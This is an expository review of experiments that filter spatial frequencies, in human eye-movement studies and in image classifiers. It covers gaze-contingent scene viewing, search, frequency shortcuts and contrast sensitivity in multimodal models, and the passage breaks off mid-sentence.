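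Someone looking at a photograph alternates between fixations, when the eye stays almost still for about a third of a second, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. The viewer takes in new detail only during fixations. Each time, the viewer examines whatever is at the centre of gaze and uses a much coarser view of the surroundings to choose where to look next. Cajar's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Eye-movement control during scene viewing*, sets out the reasoning behind the filtering experiments: removing a band of frequencies should disrupt eye movements and task performance to the extent that the viewer needs that band. Her group at the University of Potsdam then found cases in which removing the band that seemed most useful did not change how long fixations lasted.

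### Building the display

The computer mixes the original photograph with its filtered copy at every point of the screen:

shown = α(r) · foreground + [1 − α(r)] · background

Here r is the distance from the point of gaze, and the weight α falls from 1 at that point to 0 far from it. To filter the periphery, the experimenter uses the original image as the foreground and the filtered copy as the background. Swapping these images filters the centre instead.

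Cajar and colleagues let the weight fall along a hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve of the form

α(r) = ½ [1 − tanh(k(r − R))]

where R is the radius of the window and k, the steepness, was 0.06. If k is per pixel, the mix goes from 96 per cent foreground to 4 per cent over about two degrees of visual angle. The radius that a paper quotes is therefore the distance at which the two pictures are equally strong. A hard edge would have drawn a ring of new high frequencies around the point of gaze, which neither picture contained.

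The computer recalculates the mix as the eyes move. In this study, the delay from eye movement to new picture was at most 11 milliseconds, less than 4 per cent of a typical fixation. People also see poorly during a saccade, which hides some of the lag. The eye drifts slightly even during fixation, so to keep the window from trembling, the computer redrew the picture only when the eye moved faster than 186 degrees per second or when 200 milliseconds had passed.

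Two kinds of filter in two places give four conditions.

| Condition | Frequencies removed | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Central low-pass | High ones, near the gaze | A blurred patch that follows the eyes, with sharp surroundings |
| Central high-pass | Low ones, near the gaze | Outlines on grey at the centre, with normal surroundings |
| Peripheral low-pass | High ones, away from the gaze | A sharp patch that follows the eyes, with blurred surroundings |
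| Peripheral high-pass | Low ones, away from the gaze | A normal patch that follows the eyes, with outlines on grey around it |

The Potsdam group expected central low-pass and peripheral high-pass filtering to do the most harm, because each removes the band that its part of the visual field handles best. Fine detail at the centre helps to identify objects, and coarse structure in the periphery helps to pick the next place to look. Colour and brightness complicate every comparison between low-pass and high-pass filtering. Both mostly change slowly across a photograph, so a high-pass filter removes much of them along with the coarse shapes.

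### Memorising scenes

In the group's earliest study of this kind, which forms a chapter of the thesis, Laubrock, Cajar and Engbert (2013) had 11 students look at 120 colour photographs for 15 seconds each and answer a question about each one. Fixations were longer than normal with central high-pass or peripheral low-pass filtering. They did not differ detectably from normal with central low-pass or peripheral high-pass filtering, which should have been the hardest conditions. Accuracy on the questions hardly changed, ranging from 87 per cent with central high-pass filtering to 92 per cent with peripheral low-pass filtering, compared with 91 per cent for unfiltered scenes. Some questions were about colours, which may explain the lowest score.

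The follow-up by Cajar and colleagues had two experiments with 32 people each. Over two sessions, participants looked at 240 colour photographs of outdoor scenes for 12 seconds each and then chose one of three answers to a question, such as whether a playground had a sandbox, a trampoline or a slide. None of the questions were about colour. Some scenes had no filter, and others had the same filter across the whole image.

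In Experiment 1, the window always had a radius of 3.75 degrees, and the cutoff was 1.26, 3.16 or 7.94 cycles per degree. Lower cutoffs made low-pass filtering stronger and high-pass filtering weaker. In Experiment 2, the radius was 1.75, 3.75 or 5.75 degrees, and the cutoff was always 1 cycle per degree for low-pass filtering and 10 for high-pass filtering. Widening the window enlarges the filtered area if the filter is central and shrinks it if the filter is peripheral.

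Filtering lengthened fixations by about 4 per cent on average in Experiment 1 and 6 per cent in Experiment 2, but the effect varied with the type of filter and where it was applied. The following comparisons use the model that Cajar and colleagues fitted to the logarithm of fixation duration. In Experiment 1, fixations lasted about 5 per cent longer with peripheral low-pass than with peripheral high-pass filtering, while the type of central filter made a difference of less than 1 per cent. In Experiment 2, the peripheral difference was about 9 per cent, and fixations lasted about 2 per cent longer with central high-pass than with central low-pass filtering. For a 300-millisecond fixation, the differences in Experiment 2 are roughly 26 and 7 milliseconds.

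According to the abstract, which pools the experiments, fixations lengthened most with central high-pass and peripheral low-pass filtering. The peripheral result held in both experiments. The claim about central filtering is much weaker and is based on Experiment 2 and the study of 11 students.

Making the filters harsher did not always lengthen fixations further. A stronger low-pass filter did so, especially in the periphery, but strengthening a high-pass filter had almost no effect in either place. Enlarging a peripheral filter lengthened fixations steadily, while enlarging a central one from 1.75 to 5.75 degrees made no difference. With peripheral high-pass filters of small or medium size, average fixations were shorter than in unfiltered scenes. (The paper's discussion gives the sizes as medium and large, perhaps because a large window makes a small peripheral filter.)

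Saccade lengths matched expectations much better. People made longer saccades when the filter was at the centre and shorter ones when it was in the periphery, and stronger filters produced larger changes. In Experiment 2, however, the average saccade length barely changed as the peripheral filter grew in size. Cajar and colleagues looked at the whole distribution and found that people with a large low-pass filter in the periphery made more short saccades inside the clear window but also more long ones to distant parts of the scene, which cancelled out in the average. People seem to have inspected one small area thoroughly and then jumped to another.

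Filtering lowered memory scores somewhat, and lowered them further when it was stronger or covered more of the scene. In Experiment 2, filtering the whole scene roughly halved the odds of a correct answer compared with filtering part of it. But scores did not differ reliably between central and peripheral filters, and the type of filter mattered only when its strength rose from moderate to strong, which lowered scores more with low-pass filtering. Recording only the answers, as researchers do with a classifier, would have revealed very little about which frequencies people use in central and peripheral vision.

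The fully filtered scenes also show that part of the effect comes from the method. In Experiment 1, moderate and strong low-pass filters in the periphery produced longer fixations than a moderate low-pass filter over the entire scene, even though the partly filtered scenes had a clear centre. Cajar and colleagues call this a switching cost. A sharp patch in a blurred scene may compete for attention with the places where the viewer might look next. If so, the longer fixations with a peripheral filter reflect both the loss of the removed frequencies and the difference between the filtered and unfiltered regions, and that difference would not occur in ordinary viewing.

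### Spending time only where it pays

Central low-pass filtering did not produce longer fixations than central high-pass filtering. This conflicts with the usual assumption in eye-movement research that people look longer at whatever is harder to make out. Cajar and colleagues propose that people look longer only as long as the extra time yields something useful. High frequencies at the centre still show an object's outline, and low frequencies in the periphery still show where objects are, so a viewer can use them by looking a little longer. When the remaining information is too poor to justify the extra time, the eyes move on at a default pace that doesn't depend on the picture.

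This explains the pattern well, but the group developed it after an unexpected result, and some of the data have a simpler explanation. Strong high-pass filtering turns the periphery nearly plain grey. Cajar and colleagues suggest that people then choose their next target from the clear centre or pick one in the periphery with less care, either of which takes less time. Fixations could return to normal because the filter slows one of the viewer's two tasks and lets them skip part of the other.

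Experiments that remove the periphery completely give some support to the simpler explanation. In *How central and peripheral vision influence focal and ambient processing* (Srikantharajah and Ellard, 2022), 42 people looked freely at greyscale scenes for 20 seconds. Their fixation durations levelled off at about 284 milliseconds when everything beyond five degrees from the gaze was blacked out, compared with 321 in normal viewing and 311 when the central five degrees were blacked out. *Effects of Transient Loss of Vision on Head and Eye Movements* reports a similar result for people searching a virtual room. Fixations averaged 177 milliseconds without peripheral vision and about 188 both in normal viewing and without central vision. Having nothing in the periphery to choose from seems to shorten fixations, whereas a default pace would only return them to their normal length. Other experiments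 have found longer fixations when people searched with part of their view missing, so the result is not settled.

The experiments also don't show when people decide how long to look. The filter stayed the same throughout each scene, so a viewer could have adjusted each fixation to what they saw at that moment, or could have set a pace in the first second and kept to it. Cajar points this out in her thesis and suggests changing the filter during individual fixations to distinguish between these possibilities.

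### A model of when the eyes move

Laubrock and colleagues turned their account into a mathematical model of fixation length. The model has three counters. One is a timer that starts at zero when a fixation begins and triggers a saccade when it reaches a threshold. The other two represent activity related to central and peripheral vision. Each counter moves in single steps at random moments, so fixations vary in length even when the picture stays the same.

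The timer steps at an average rate of

w = N / t

where N is its threshold and t the average time it needs when nothing slows it. The fitted values were 9 steps and 253 milliseconds, or one step every 28 milliseconds. The central and peripheral counters step at j and k times this rate. They tend to climb to thresholds of their own (33 for the centre and 22 for the periphery) and then fall back. Whenever the central count C is above the peripheral count P, the timer slows down to

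w′ = w / [1 + ρ(C − P)/33]

where ρ sets the strength of the slowing and came out at 4.37. If the central count is five steps ahead, for example, the denominator is 1.66 and the timer runs at 60 per cent of its normal speed. If the periphery is ahead, the timer runs normally. An active centre therefore holds the eyes in place, and an active periphery releases them.

The group fitted the model separately to each of the 11 participants. The model closely reproduced the averages and the full spread of fixation lengths. The table gives the average fitted rates, and its last column shows the share of time the centre was slowing the timer.

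| Condition | Central rate, j | Peripheral rate, k | Timer slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.61 | 3.15 | 43% |
| Central low-pass | 2.58 | as unfiltered | 43% |
| Central high-pass | 3.44 | as unfiltered | 57% |
| Peripheral low-pass | as unfiltered | 2.53 | 53% |
| Peripheral high-pass | as unfiltered | 3.06 | 45% |

The two conditions that left fixations unchanged needed almost no change in the rates at which activity built up. Central high-pass filtering lengthened fixations by making central activity build up faster, while peripheral low-pass filtering did so by making peripheral activity build up more slowly.

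The fit shows that a single mechanism could produce all five distributions, but it is much weaker evidence that people judge whether looking longer is worthwhile. Four of the model's 12 adjustable parameters are rates fitted to the four filter conditions. The model doesn't process images or calculate how useful a blurred region is, so the idea that viewers give up on looking longer is the researchers' interpretation of the fitted rates. Laubrock and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no mechanism for setting these rates from the filter's properties.

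The blackout experiments are also hard to explain with the model if its peripheral counter, P, represents the processing of what is in the periphery. A black periphery offers nothing to process, so P should stay low and fixations should lengthen. Instead, fixations shortened in both studies. The model could match this only if P rose at least as fast as normal when the periphery was black, or if some other rate changed too.

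### Finding an object and recognising it

A memory task gives people little reason to look at any particular thing, and they can prepare for it in many ways. Object search is easier to interpret because each search has two parts. In *How spatial frequencies and color drive object search in real-world scenes*, Cajar, Engbert and Laubrock (2020) measured scanning time, from the start of the search to the first fixation on the target, and verification time, from that fixation to the viewer's answer.

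Two hundred people searched scenes for objects, half in colour and half in greyscale versions of the same scenes. Each person saw a picture of an object, such as a watering can, and then decided as fast as possible whether it was in the scene. The object might be in a likely place (on the lawn), in an unlikely one (on the roof of a shed), or missing. The window had a radius of five degrees, and the cutoffs were 1 cycle per degree for the low-pass filter and 9 for the high-pass filter.

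Without a filter, people found 83 per cent of the targets in colour scenes and 78 per cent in greyscale ones. Central low-pass filtering greatly reduced accuracy in colour and reduced it to chance in greyscale. The other three filters reduced accuracy slightly in colour and had no reliable effect in greyscale.

Performance at "chance" is hard to interpret here because the analysis covers only the scenes that contained the target. A person who guessed at random would be right on half of those scenes, but so would a person who recognised half the targets and answered "absent" whenever in doubt. The second person would also be right on nearly every scene without a target, so telling the two apart requires the answers to those scenes. The loss is large in either case, but it is safer to conclude that people missed about half the targets than that they could not identify objects at all.

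The times differ very clearly between central and peripheral filtering. The percentages below are changes from unfiltered search, calculated from the researchers' fitted differences in log time.

| Change from unfiltered search | Central low-pass | Central high-pass | Peripheral low-pass | Peripheral high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning time, colour | +2% | +6% | +54% | +75% |
| Scanning time, greyscale | +6% | +8% | +49% | +42% |
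| Verification time, colour | +99% | +21% | +6% | +7% |
| Verification time, greyscale | +136% | +12% | +3% | +9% |
| Fixation duration, colour | +9% | +11% | +6% | +4% |
| Fixation duration, greyscale | +7% | +8% | +6% | +6% |

Peripheral filters made targets harder to find but hardly affected recognition once the viewer was looking at them, while central filters impaired recognition but hardly affected search. Blurring central vision impaired recognition far more than removing coarse structure there. Central blur doubled the time viewers took to verify a target in colour scenes and more than doubled it in greyscale scenes.

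In colour scenes, people found targets faster with a blurred periphery than with a high-pass filtered one, but in greyscale scenes the difference disappeared. Cajar and colleagues conclude that a blurred periphery helps searchers mainly because it keeps patches of colour, such as the red of a mug they are looking for, which high-pass filtering removes. This explanation may apply only to search, since an earlier Potsdam study with greyscale scenes found considerable differences between the two peripheral filters when people memorised the scene and watched for a small target.

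The default-timing pattern is weak in these data. All four filters lengthened fixations, including peripheral high-pass filtering. In colour scenes, peripheral low-pass filtering lengthened them slightly more than peripheral high-pass filtering, as before, but the difference between the central filters was not reliable. In greyscale scenes, the type of filter made no difference to fixation length in either part of the visual field. People can keep to their normal pace when they memorise a scene with a high-pass filtered periphery, but whatever lets them do this seems not to work in the same way when they search a scene.

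The two studies differed in their filters as well as their tasks. The search study used Gaussian filters, which cut off much more sharply than the Butterworth filters of the memory study. Both studies used a low-pass cutoff of 1 cycle per degree in at least one experiment, but with that cutoff the Gaussian filter leaves about 0.4 per cent of the amplitude at 4 cycles per degree, while the Butterworth filter leaves 24 per cent. This stronger blur may explain some of the harm that central blur did to search.

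The group's full public data set allows a cleaner comparison. *Potsdam Eye-Movement Corpus for Scene Memorization and Search* (Cajar, Engbert and Laubrock, 2022) describes a second session in which the same 200 people memorised 90 other scenes under the same filters, viewing each for seven seconds. The corpus contains every fixation, the scenes and hand-drawn outlines of the objects in them, for testing models of where people look and for how long. In an example scene, fixations were more scattered when the periphery was high-pass filtered than when the scene was unfiltered. A neural network trained on other images to predict where people look showed the same difference.

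### Whether fine detail helps in the periphery

According to Cajar and colleagues, strengthening a peripheral high-pass filter has little effect because the periphery cannot resolve high frequencies, which are therefore of little use for choosing where to look. Other researchers had found peripheral high frequencies quite useful. In two studies of object search, from 2013 and 2014, Nuthmann blurred either the centre or the periphery. Blurring the periphery made people slower to find the target, blurring the centre made them slower to verify it, and both lengthened fixations. Cajar's group at Potsdam takes these results to suggest that efficient search needs high frequencies in both regions.

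van Diepen and Wampers (1998), in *Scene Exploration with Fourier-Filtered Peripheral Information*, describe an earlier moving-window study that went further. In that study, people exploring a scene benefited more from high frequencies in the periphery than from low ones. Their own experiment asked when in a fixation the peripheral information matters. They degraded the periphery for only the first 150 milliseconds of each fixation, by low-pass, band-pass or high-pass filtering, by dimming it, or by blanking it out. For the rest of the fixation the whole scene was normal. None of this had much effect on how people explored, and the three types of filter did not differ reliably.

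That result doesn't show which peripheral frequencies are more useful, because people had the intact periphery for the second half of a typical fixation and could wait for it. But it is relevant to the Potsdam model, in which central and peripheral activity both build up from the start of a fixation. If people used peripheral information that early, blanking it out for 150 milliseconds should have impaired their performance. Cajar cites a 2014 experiment by Ludwig and colleagues as evidence for parallel processing from the start, but that experiment used small striped patches on a plain background, and the results may differ for photographs.

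Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies used different cutoffs for high frequencies. In the 2013 Potsdam study, the high-pass filter mainly removed frequencies below 0.8 cycles per degree, leaving a wide range that people can see far into the periphery. Saccades were slightly longer with the high-pass periphery than with the blurred one. Laubrock and colleagues concluded that high frequencies matter more for choosing saccade targets than they had assumed. In the later studies, the high-pass cutoff was as high as 9 or 10 cycles per degree, close to the finest detail the screen could show. By the group's own estimates, such frequencies become invisible less than ten degrees from the point of gaze. In the later memory study, saccades were shorter with the high-pass periphery.

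With the later cutoffs, the low-pass filter at 1 cycle per degree and the high-pass filter at 9 both remove most of the frequencies in between, a range of more than three octaves that includes much of what the periphery can see. The two filters slowed greyscale search by similar amounts, possibly because both removed this middle band. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether the lowest or the highest frequencies help more. It does show that people searching with their peripheral vision use some frequencies above 1 cycle per degree, since they took about 50% longer to find the target without them. The Potsdam data agree with Nuthmann's on this point.

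The shared band matters less to the conclusion at the centre of gaze. Both central filters remove most of it, yet with the high-pass filter, accuracy for greyscale scenes stayed normal and verification took only 12 per cent longer. The finest detail, together with any lower frequencies the filter let through, was nearly enough to recognise an object.

### Looking somewhere else

People in these experiments could respond to a filter by moving their eyes. When the centre of their vision was blurred during verification, they made many more saccades that reversed the direction of the previous one. Cajar and colleagues think people were looking back and forth between the target and its surroundings. Because the blur moved with the gaze, people could see the target without the added blur only in peripheral vision, by looking more than five degrees away from it. With a peripheral filter, people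 made shorter saccades and about 20 to 35 per cent more fixations while searching, and they kept their accuracy close to normal by taking longer.

Attention moves along with the eyes. Cajar, Schneeweiß and colleagues (2016), in *Coupling of attention and saccades when viewing scenes*, asked people to memorise greyscale scenes and also to report a small green circle that occasionally appeared for up to 300 milliseconds. In one experiment, with 30 participants, the circle was always 7.5 degrees from the gaze. Because the background can affect how visible a circle is, the researchers first adjusted its transparency so that each person detected it 75 per cent of the time on unfiltered, low-pass and high-pass scenes alike. With a filter in the periphery, people missed more of these circles, but in a companion experiment they detected circles near the gaze as well as usual. A central filter had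 the opposite effect. Since the circles had been equally visible on all three kinds of scene, people most likely withdrew attention from the filtered region.

A gaze-contingent filter therefore changes where people look, how they divide their attention and which parts of the scene they eventually see clearly, as well as the frequencies that reach one part of the eye. When a peripheral filter leaves accuracy unchanged, the removed band may have been unnecessary, or the person may have recovered it by moving the clear window to each part of the scene in turn. The second explanation clearly applies to greyscale search, where accuracy held steady but finding the target took almost 50% longer. It could not explain stable accuracy in a classifier that receives one fixed picture, because the classifier cannot move a clear window over the scene.

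Even for people, the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In the 2013 memory study, central low-pass filtering did not detectably change the length of fixations, which by the original reasoning would mean that central vision has little need for high frequencies. In greyscale search, the same type of filter doubled verification time and made people miss about half the targets. These experiments support the claim that people need detail above about 1 cycle per degree within five degrees of where they are looking to recognise a particular object quickly in a greyscale photograph. They do not support the general claim that central vision uses high frequencies and peripheral vision uses low ones, because the part about peripheral vision held when people searched colour scenes but not when the same scenes were grey.

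## Removing frequency bands from the images a classifier sees

Filtering the images a classifier sees is far easier than filtering a scene to follow someone's gaze, but the results are not much easier to interpret, because different accuracy curves from the same classifier can seem to show that different bands matter most.

### The procedure

1. Transform. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel of a test picture.
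2. Mask. Multiply the amplitude at every frequency f by H(f). Besides low-pass and high-pass masks with a cutoff r, researchers use band-stop masks, which remove one range, such as the octave from r to 2r, and keep everything else.
3. Invert. Apply the inverse transform to turn the result back into a picture.
4. Classify. Run the network on the picture with its weights unchanged and record its answer.
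5. Plot. Repeat this for every test picture and a series of cutoffs, and plot the percentage correct against the cutoff.

Two details can change the result. A high-pass mask also removes the picture's average brightness, which is its component at zero frequency. Unless the researcher adds a mean grey back, the network gets pictures centred on black, and any loss of accuracy may be due to the brightness. The other detail is the unit. Many papers describe a Gaussian filter by the standard deviation of the blur, σ, in pixels. For a picture N pixels wide, this corresponds to a width in frequency of

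s = N / (2πσ) cycles per image

so a 10-pixel blur of a 224-pixel picture leaves a grating of 3.6 cycles per image with 61 per cent of its amplitude.

### Why three curves can disagree

A low-pass curve rises from chance, when the mask removes everything, to the accuracy for intact pictures. Its height at a given cutoff measures how sufficient the frequencies below that cutoff are, and the gap between that height and the intact accuracy measures how necessary the frequencies above it are. A high-pass curve measures the sufficiency of the frequencies above the cutoff and the necessity of those below it. A band-stop curve measures the necessity of one band at a time, staying near the intact accuracy except where the other bands cannot make up for the missing one.

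Suppose the adding classifier described earlier had three bands instead of two, each averaging +1.5 for cats and −1.5 for dogs with a standard deviation of 1. It would be right 93.3 per cent of the time with any one band, 98.3 per cent with any two and 99.5 per cent with all three. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each band would seem to contribute, judging by each curve.

| Curve | Low band | Middle band | High band |
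|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass, adding bands from the bottom up | 43.3 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| High-pass, adding bands from the top down | 1.2 | 5.0 | 43.3 |
| Band-stop, removing one band | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each band supplies a third of the evidence, but someone who saw only the low-pass curve would probably conclude that this classifier uses low frequencies. The steps in a low-pass or high-pass curve depend on the order in which the bands are restored, because evidence shared between bands is attributed to whichever is restored first. The band-stop curve doesn't depend on order, but it doesn't show shared evidence at all.

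Interactions between bands have the opposite effect. For the matching classifier, which compares two bands, the losses from removing each one add up to more than the total possible loss. The width of the bands also affects how important each one looks. Octave-wide bands hold roughly equal energy in an average photograph, but if each band spans, say, 20 cycles per image, the lowest one holds most of the energy and so looks the most important.

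### Surface regularities in small pictures

The early experiments used tiny pictures. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) used 32-by-32-pixel images from two datasets: CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They wanted to know how networks could do so well on new photographs yet fail on pictures with changes too slight to bother a person. They hypothesised that, instead of abstract concepts, networks learn surface statistical regularities, which are superficial patterns that go with a category in both the training and test photographs. They filtered the images to change these patterns while keeping the objects recognisable.

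One mask removed all frequencies above 11 cycles per image in CIFAR-10 and above 4.25 in SVHN. The other removed the same random 10 per cent of Fourier components from every image. The table gives the errors of a 200-layer network trained on intact images.

| Test errors (%) | Intact | Low-pass | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| SVHN | 1.9 | 8.3 | 2.4 |

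The low-pass result for CIFAR-10 is evidence that the network needs the highest frequencies for some of its accuracy, since it made more than four times as many errors without them. It still labelled 77 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A 92-layer network did slightly worse throughout, so doubling the depth did not help.

The further conclusion about surface regularities is less certain. Jo and Bengio printed sample pictures to show that people could still recognise the objects, but they did not measure human accuracy. Their frequency masks also had hard edges, which can add ripples to the pictures, so some of the errors may come from the ripples and not from the missing detail. The low-pass pictures did still contain most of the information the task needed, since a network of the same design had an error rate of only 7.1 per cent on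 them when it was trained on such pictures.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split individual CIFAR-10 pictures at 12 cycles per image. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part looks like faint, meaningless speckle. The paper includes eight pictures for which a ResNet-18 labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. For these eight, the high band was both sufficient and necessary for a correct label, which makes it likely that the network relied on it. Removal alone can establish little more than that. The researchers selected these eight because they fit this pattern, so the pictures show that such cases exist but not that they are common.

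People can see the high frequencies in a CIFAR-10 picture, although the paper's explanation assumes that they perceive only the low-frequency part. If the picture fills three degrees of the visual field, 12 cycles per image is 4 cycles per degree, the frequency at which Campbell and Robson found sensitivity highest. People probably see nothing in the speckle because its contrast is low and it has no outline they recognise.

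Wang and colleagues tested an object detector, a network that finds and labels every object in a scene, on 5,000 larger photographs. They scored it by mean average precision, which rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. With the split at 128 cycles per image, the detector scored 35.6 per cent on the intact photographs, 27.5 per cent on their low-frequency parts and 10.7 per cent on their high-frequency parts. The scores for the two parts add up to 38.2, more than the score for the intact photographs, so they can't be read as each band's share of the detector's performance. In 1,684 of the photographs, the detector did better on some objects when the high frequencies were removed. A band can therefore be necessary on average but harmful in particular cases, and an average curve shows only the net effect.

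### People and networks on the same filtered pictures

Unlike these experiments, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people as well as networks. It used 12 kinds of distortion, including low-pass and high-pass filtering. Each trial showed a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then visual noise for another 200 to limit further processing in the brain. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or truck. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories within each of the 16, so every breed of dog counted towards "dog".

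Six people took part in each filtering experiment. The photographs were grey and three degrees wide, so someone looking at the middle saw the whole picture with central vision, and the comparison doesn't test peripheral vision. Participants also had no time for a second look, which prevented much of the compensation seen in the Potsdam experiments.

Three networks that were well known at the time, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, were much less accurate than people under both filters. As the images got harder, the networks increasingly gave the same few answers, while people kept spreading theirs across the 16 categories. With strong added noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. Networks trained on a distortion were more accurate than people on that distortion, so unfamiliarity with the distorted images may partly explain the other networks' errors.

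In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) turned this work into a benchmark called model-vs-human. They tested 90 observers and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, and showed the same pictures to several people to compare errors picture by picture. By then, the best models, most of them trained on far more data, were more accurate than people on high-pass pictures, but still less accurate on low-pass pictures.

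Both results show what information is enough for a classifier to recognise images, but not whether it relies on that information when given the full image. The high-pass result may not be mainly about fine detail. The researchers made the high-pass images by subtracting a blurred copy from the original and adding back a mean grey. The strongest filters left an almost plain grey square, but contrast too low for a person to see in 200 milliseconds can still be present in the pixel values.

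Results for SimCLR, a family of networks that learn from pictures without labels, suggest the same. SimCLR networks did much better than the other label-free networks on high-pass pictures, low-contrast pictures and pictures with added noise. Networks trained with labels and the same random crops, colour changes and blurring did just as well, so the gain came from the altered training pictures. Training on colour changes could well teach a network to cope with faint pictures, whatever frequencies they contain.

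The benchmark also measures error consistency, the extent to which two observers err on the same pictures beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities a and b, the agreement expected by chance is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would therefore agree on 68 per cent of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 78 per cent, κ is 0.10 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.31.

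More accurate models made more human-like errors on low-pass pictures but not on high-pass ones. Models and people may use fine detail differently, but part of this result could come from the use of κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. Once a model is more accurate than people, its highest possible κ falls as its accuracy rises. For example, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time and a person who is right 70 per cent of the time can agree on at most 75 per cent of pictures, and chance alone gives 68 per cent. Their κ cannot exceed 0.22, even if the person misclassifies every picture the model does.

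Later models have raised the overall scores. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large open version of CLIP classifies 78 per cent of the benchmark's pictures correctly and has an error consistency with people of 0.28. Blurring the pictures first raises its error consistency to 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures. These figures are averages over the whole benchmark, so they don't show whether people are still better at recognising blurred objects.

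### Frequency shortcuts

Accuracy curves average over categories as well as pictures, and a network may need quite different frequencies for a zebra and for a ship. A group at the University of Twente looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise one particular category. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, find them in four steps:

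1. Take all the pictures of one category and remove a single frequency from them.
2. Record how much the network's loss rises. The loss is the penalty used in training, and it grows as the network gives the right category a lower probability.
3. Do this for every frequency, rank the frequencies by the rise in loss and keep the top 5 per cent.
4. Filter every test picture, whatever its category, so that only those frequencies remain, and classify the results.

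The last step gives a true positive rate, which is the proportion of the category's own pictures that the network still labels correctly, and a false positive rate, which is the proportion of other pictures that it now puts in that category. Wang and colleagues take high values of both as the sign of a shortcut.

They first tested the idea on artificial 32-by-32-pixel images, where they could choose which of four frequency bands each category occupied. One category contained frequencies from all four. In two of the four data sets, removing two of the bands changed the network's accuracy on that category by only one percentage point, so the network didn't need half the spectrum to recognize the category, even though that half carried part of the pattern. The networks also learned the most distinctive category first, even when it occupied only the highest band, which is evidence against a general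 bias toward low frequencies in classification.

The procedure for photographs has a weakness expected from the adding classifier. If many frequencies share the evidence, removing them one at a time makes none of them seem to matter. In a follow-up, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) search for sets of frequencies that work together, testing directly whether each set is sufficient for classification. They cut the spectrum into large patches, draw many random selections of 60 per cent of the patches, and measure the loss for each category when only those patches remain. They then divide the best selections into smaller patches and repeat. After six rounds, about 5 per cent of the spectrum is left (0.6⁶ is 0.047).

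The table compares the two methods on a ResNet-18 and ten ImageNet categories, of which it lists six. All figures are percentages.

| Category | True positives, intact pictures | True positives, one-at-a-time ranking | False positives, one-at-a-time ranking | True positives, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96 | 80 | 12 | 70 |
| Siamese cat | 98 | 80 | 4 | 98 |
| Container ship | 94 | 54 | 19 | 76 |
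| Airliner | 96 | 8 | 0.4 | 88 |
| Ox | 92 | 2 | 3 | 90 |
| Wagon | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer changed almost completely for airliners and oxen. A twentieth of the spectrum was nearly enough for recognising an airliner, but it seemed useless when the twentieth was chosen using the one-at-a-time ranking, which gave a different part of the spectrum.

How far these sets of frequencies are enough to identify a category depends on the false positives. Each category had 50 test pictures, so a false positive rate of 12 per cent means that the network labelled 53 other pictures as zebras, along with 40 real zebras. It labelled 40 real Siamese cats and 16 other pictures as Siamese cats. This is better evidence that the frequencies distinguish the category, although the zebra set scores better on the researchers' criterion. The most extreme case was a ResNet-18 trained on photographs with altered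 textures. When the test pictures were filtered, it recognised 98 per cent of the Siamese cats but also labelled 55 per cent of the other pictures as Siamese cats.

A high false positive rate might mean that the network uses the remaining frequencies as evidence for a cat, and that filtering leaves some of that evidence in every picture. It might also mean that the network defaults to "Siamese cat" when it cannot recognise anything, much as ResNet-152 defaulted to "bottle". Keeping a random 5 per cent of the frequencies would help distinguish these explanations.

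The question matters more for the joint search, which looks for the frequencies that most favour a category and uses only the true positive rate to decide whether that category has a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues applied the search to four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the strongest shortcut in ResNet-18 was for "window screen". The network recognised 66 per cent of window screen images when they were intact and 94 per cent when they were filtered. It may recognise fine mesh well and do better without the rest of the picture. But keeping only a sparse set of frequencies tends to give any picture a regular ripple, which looks rather like a window screen.

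Whether a set of frequencies is sufficient also depends on the network. The 2023 ranking used the network trained on altered textures to choose frequencies for container ships. With only those frequencies, that network recognised 6 per cent of container ships, while a vision transformer recognised 92 per cent. Wang and colleagues present this as a shortcut that transfers between networks, but the first network could hardly use these frequencies to recognise container ships, so it had no shortcut here that could transfer.

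A set of frequencies can be sufficient for a network to recognise a category without being what the network relies on. One of the four ImageNet networks, a compact transformer, did better on intact pictures of its strongest shortcut categories than on the filtered ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was using other information as well. Their best evidence for reliance comes from unfiltered pictures. The networks were more accurate for shortcut categories than for the rest on photographs, but less accurate for them on cartoons, paintings and toys, which mostly lack the original textures. Reliance on texture would produce this pattern, but the comparison is between different categories, and some things are harder to recognise in a drawing for other reasons.

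### Equal removal in models that answer in words

Multimodal language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words, so a researcher can ask them what an experimenter would ask a person. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used this to measure contrast sensitivity in eight openly available models. They showed each model noise confined to one frequency band, at 160 contrasts from zero to 0.8, and asked whether there was a pattern in the image, in 25 different wordings. To the proportion of "yes" answers at each contrast c they fitted the curve

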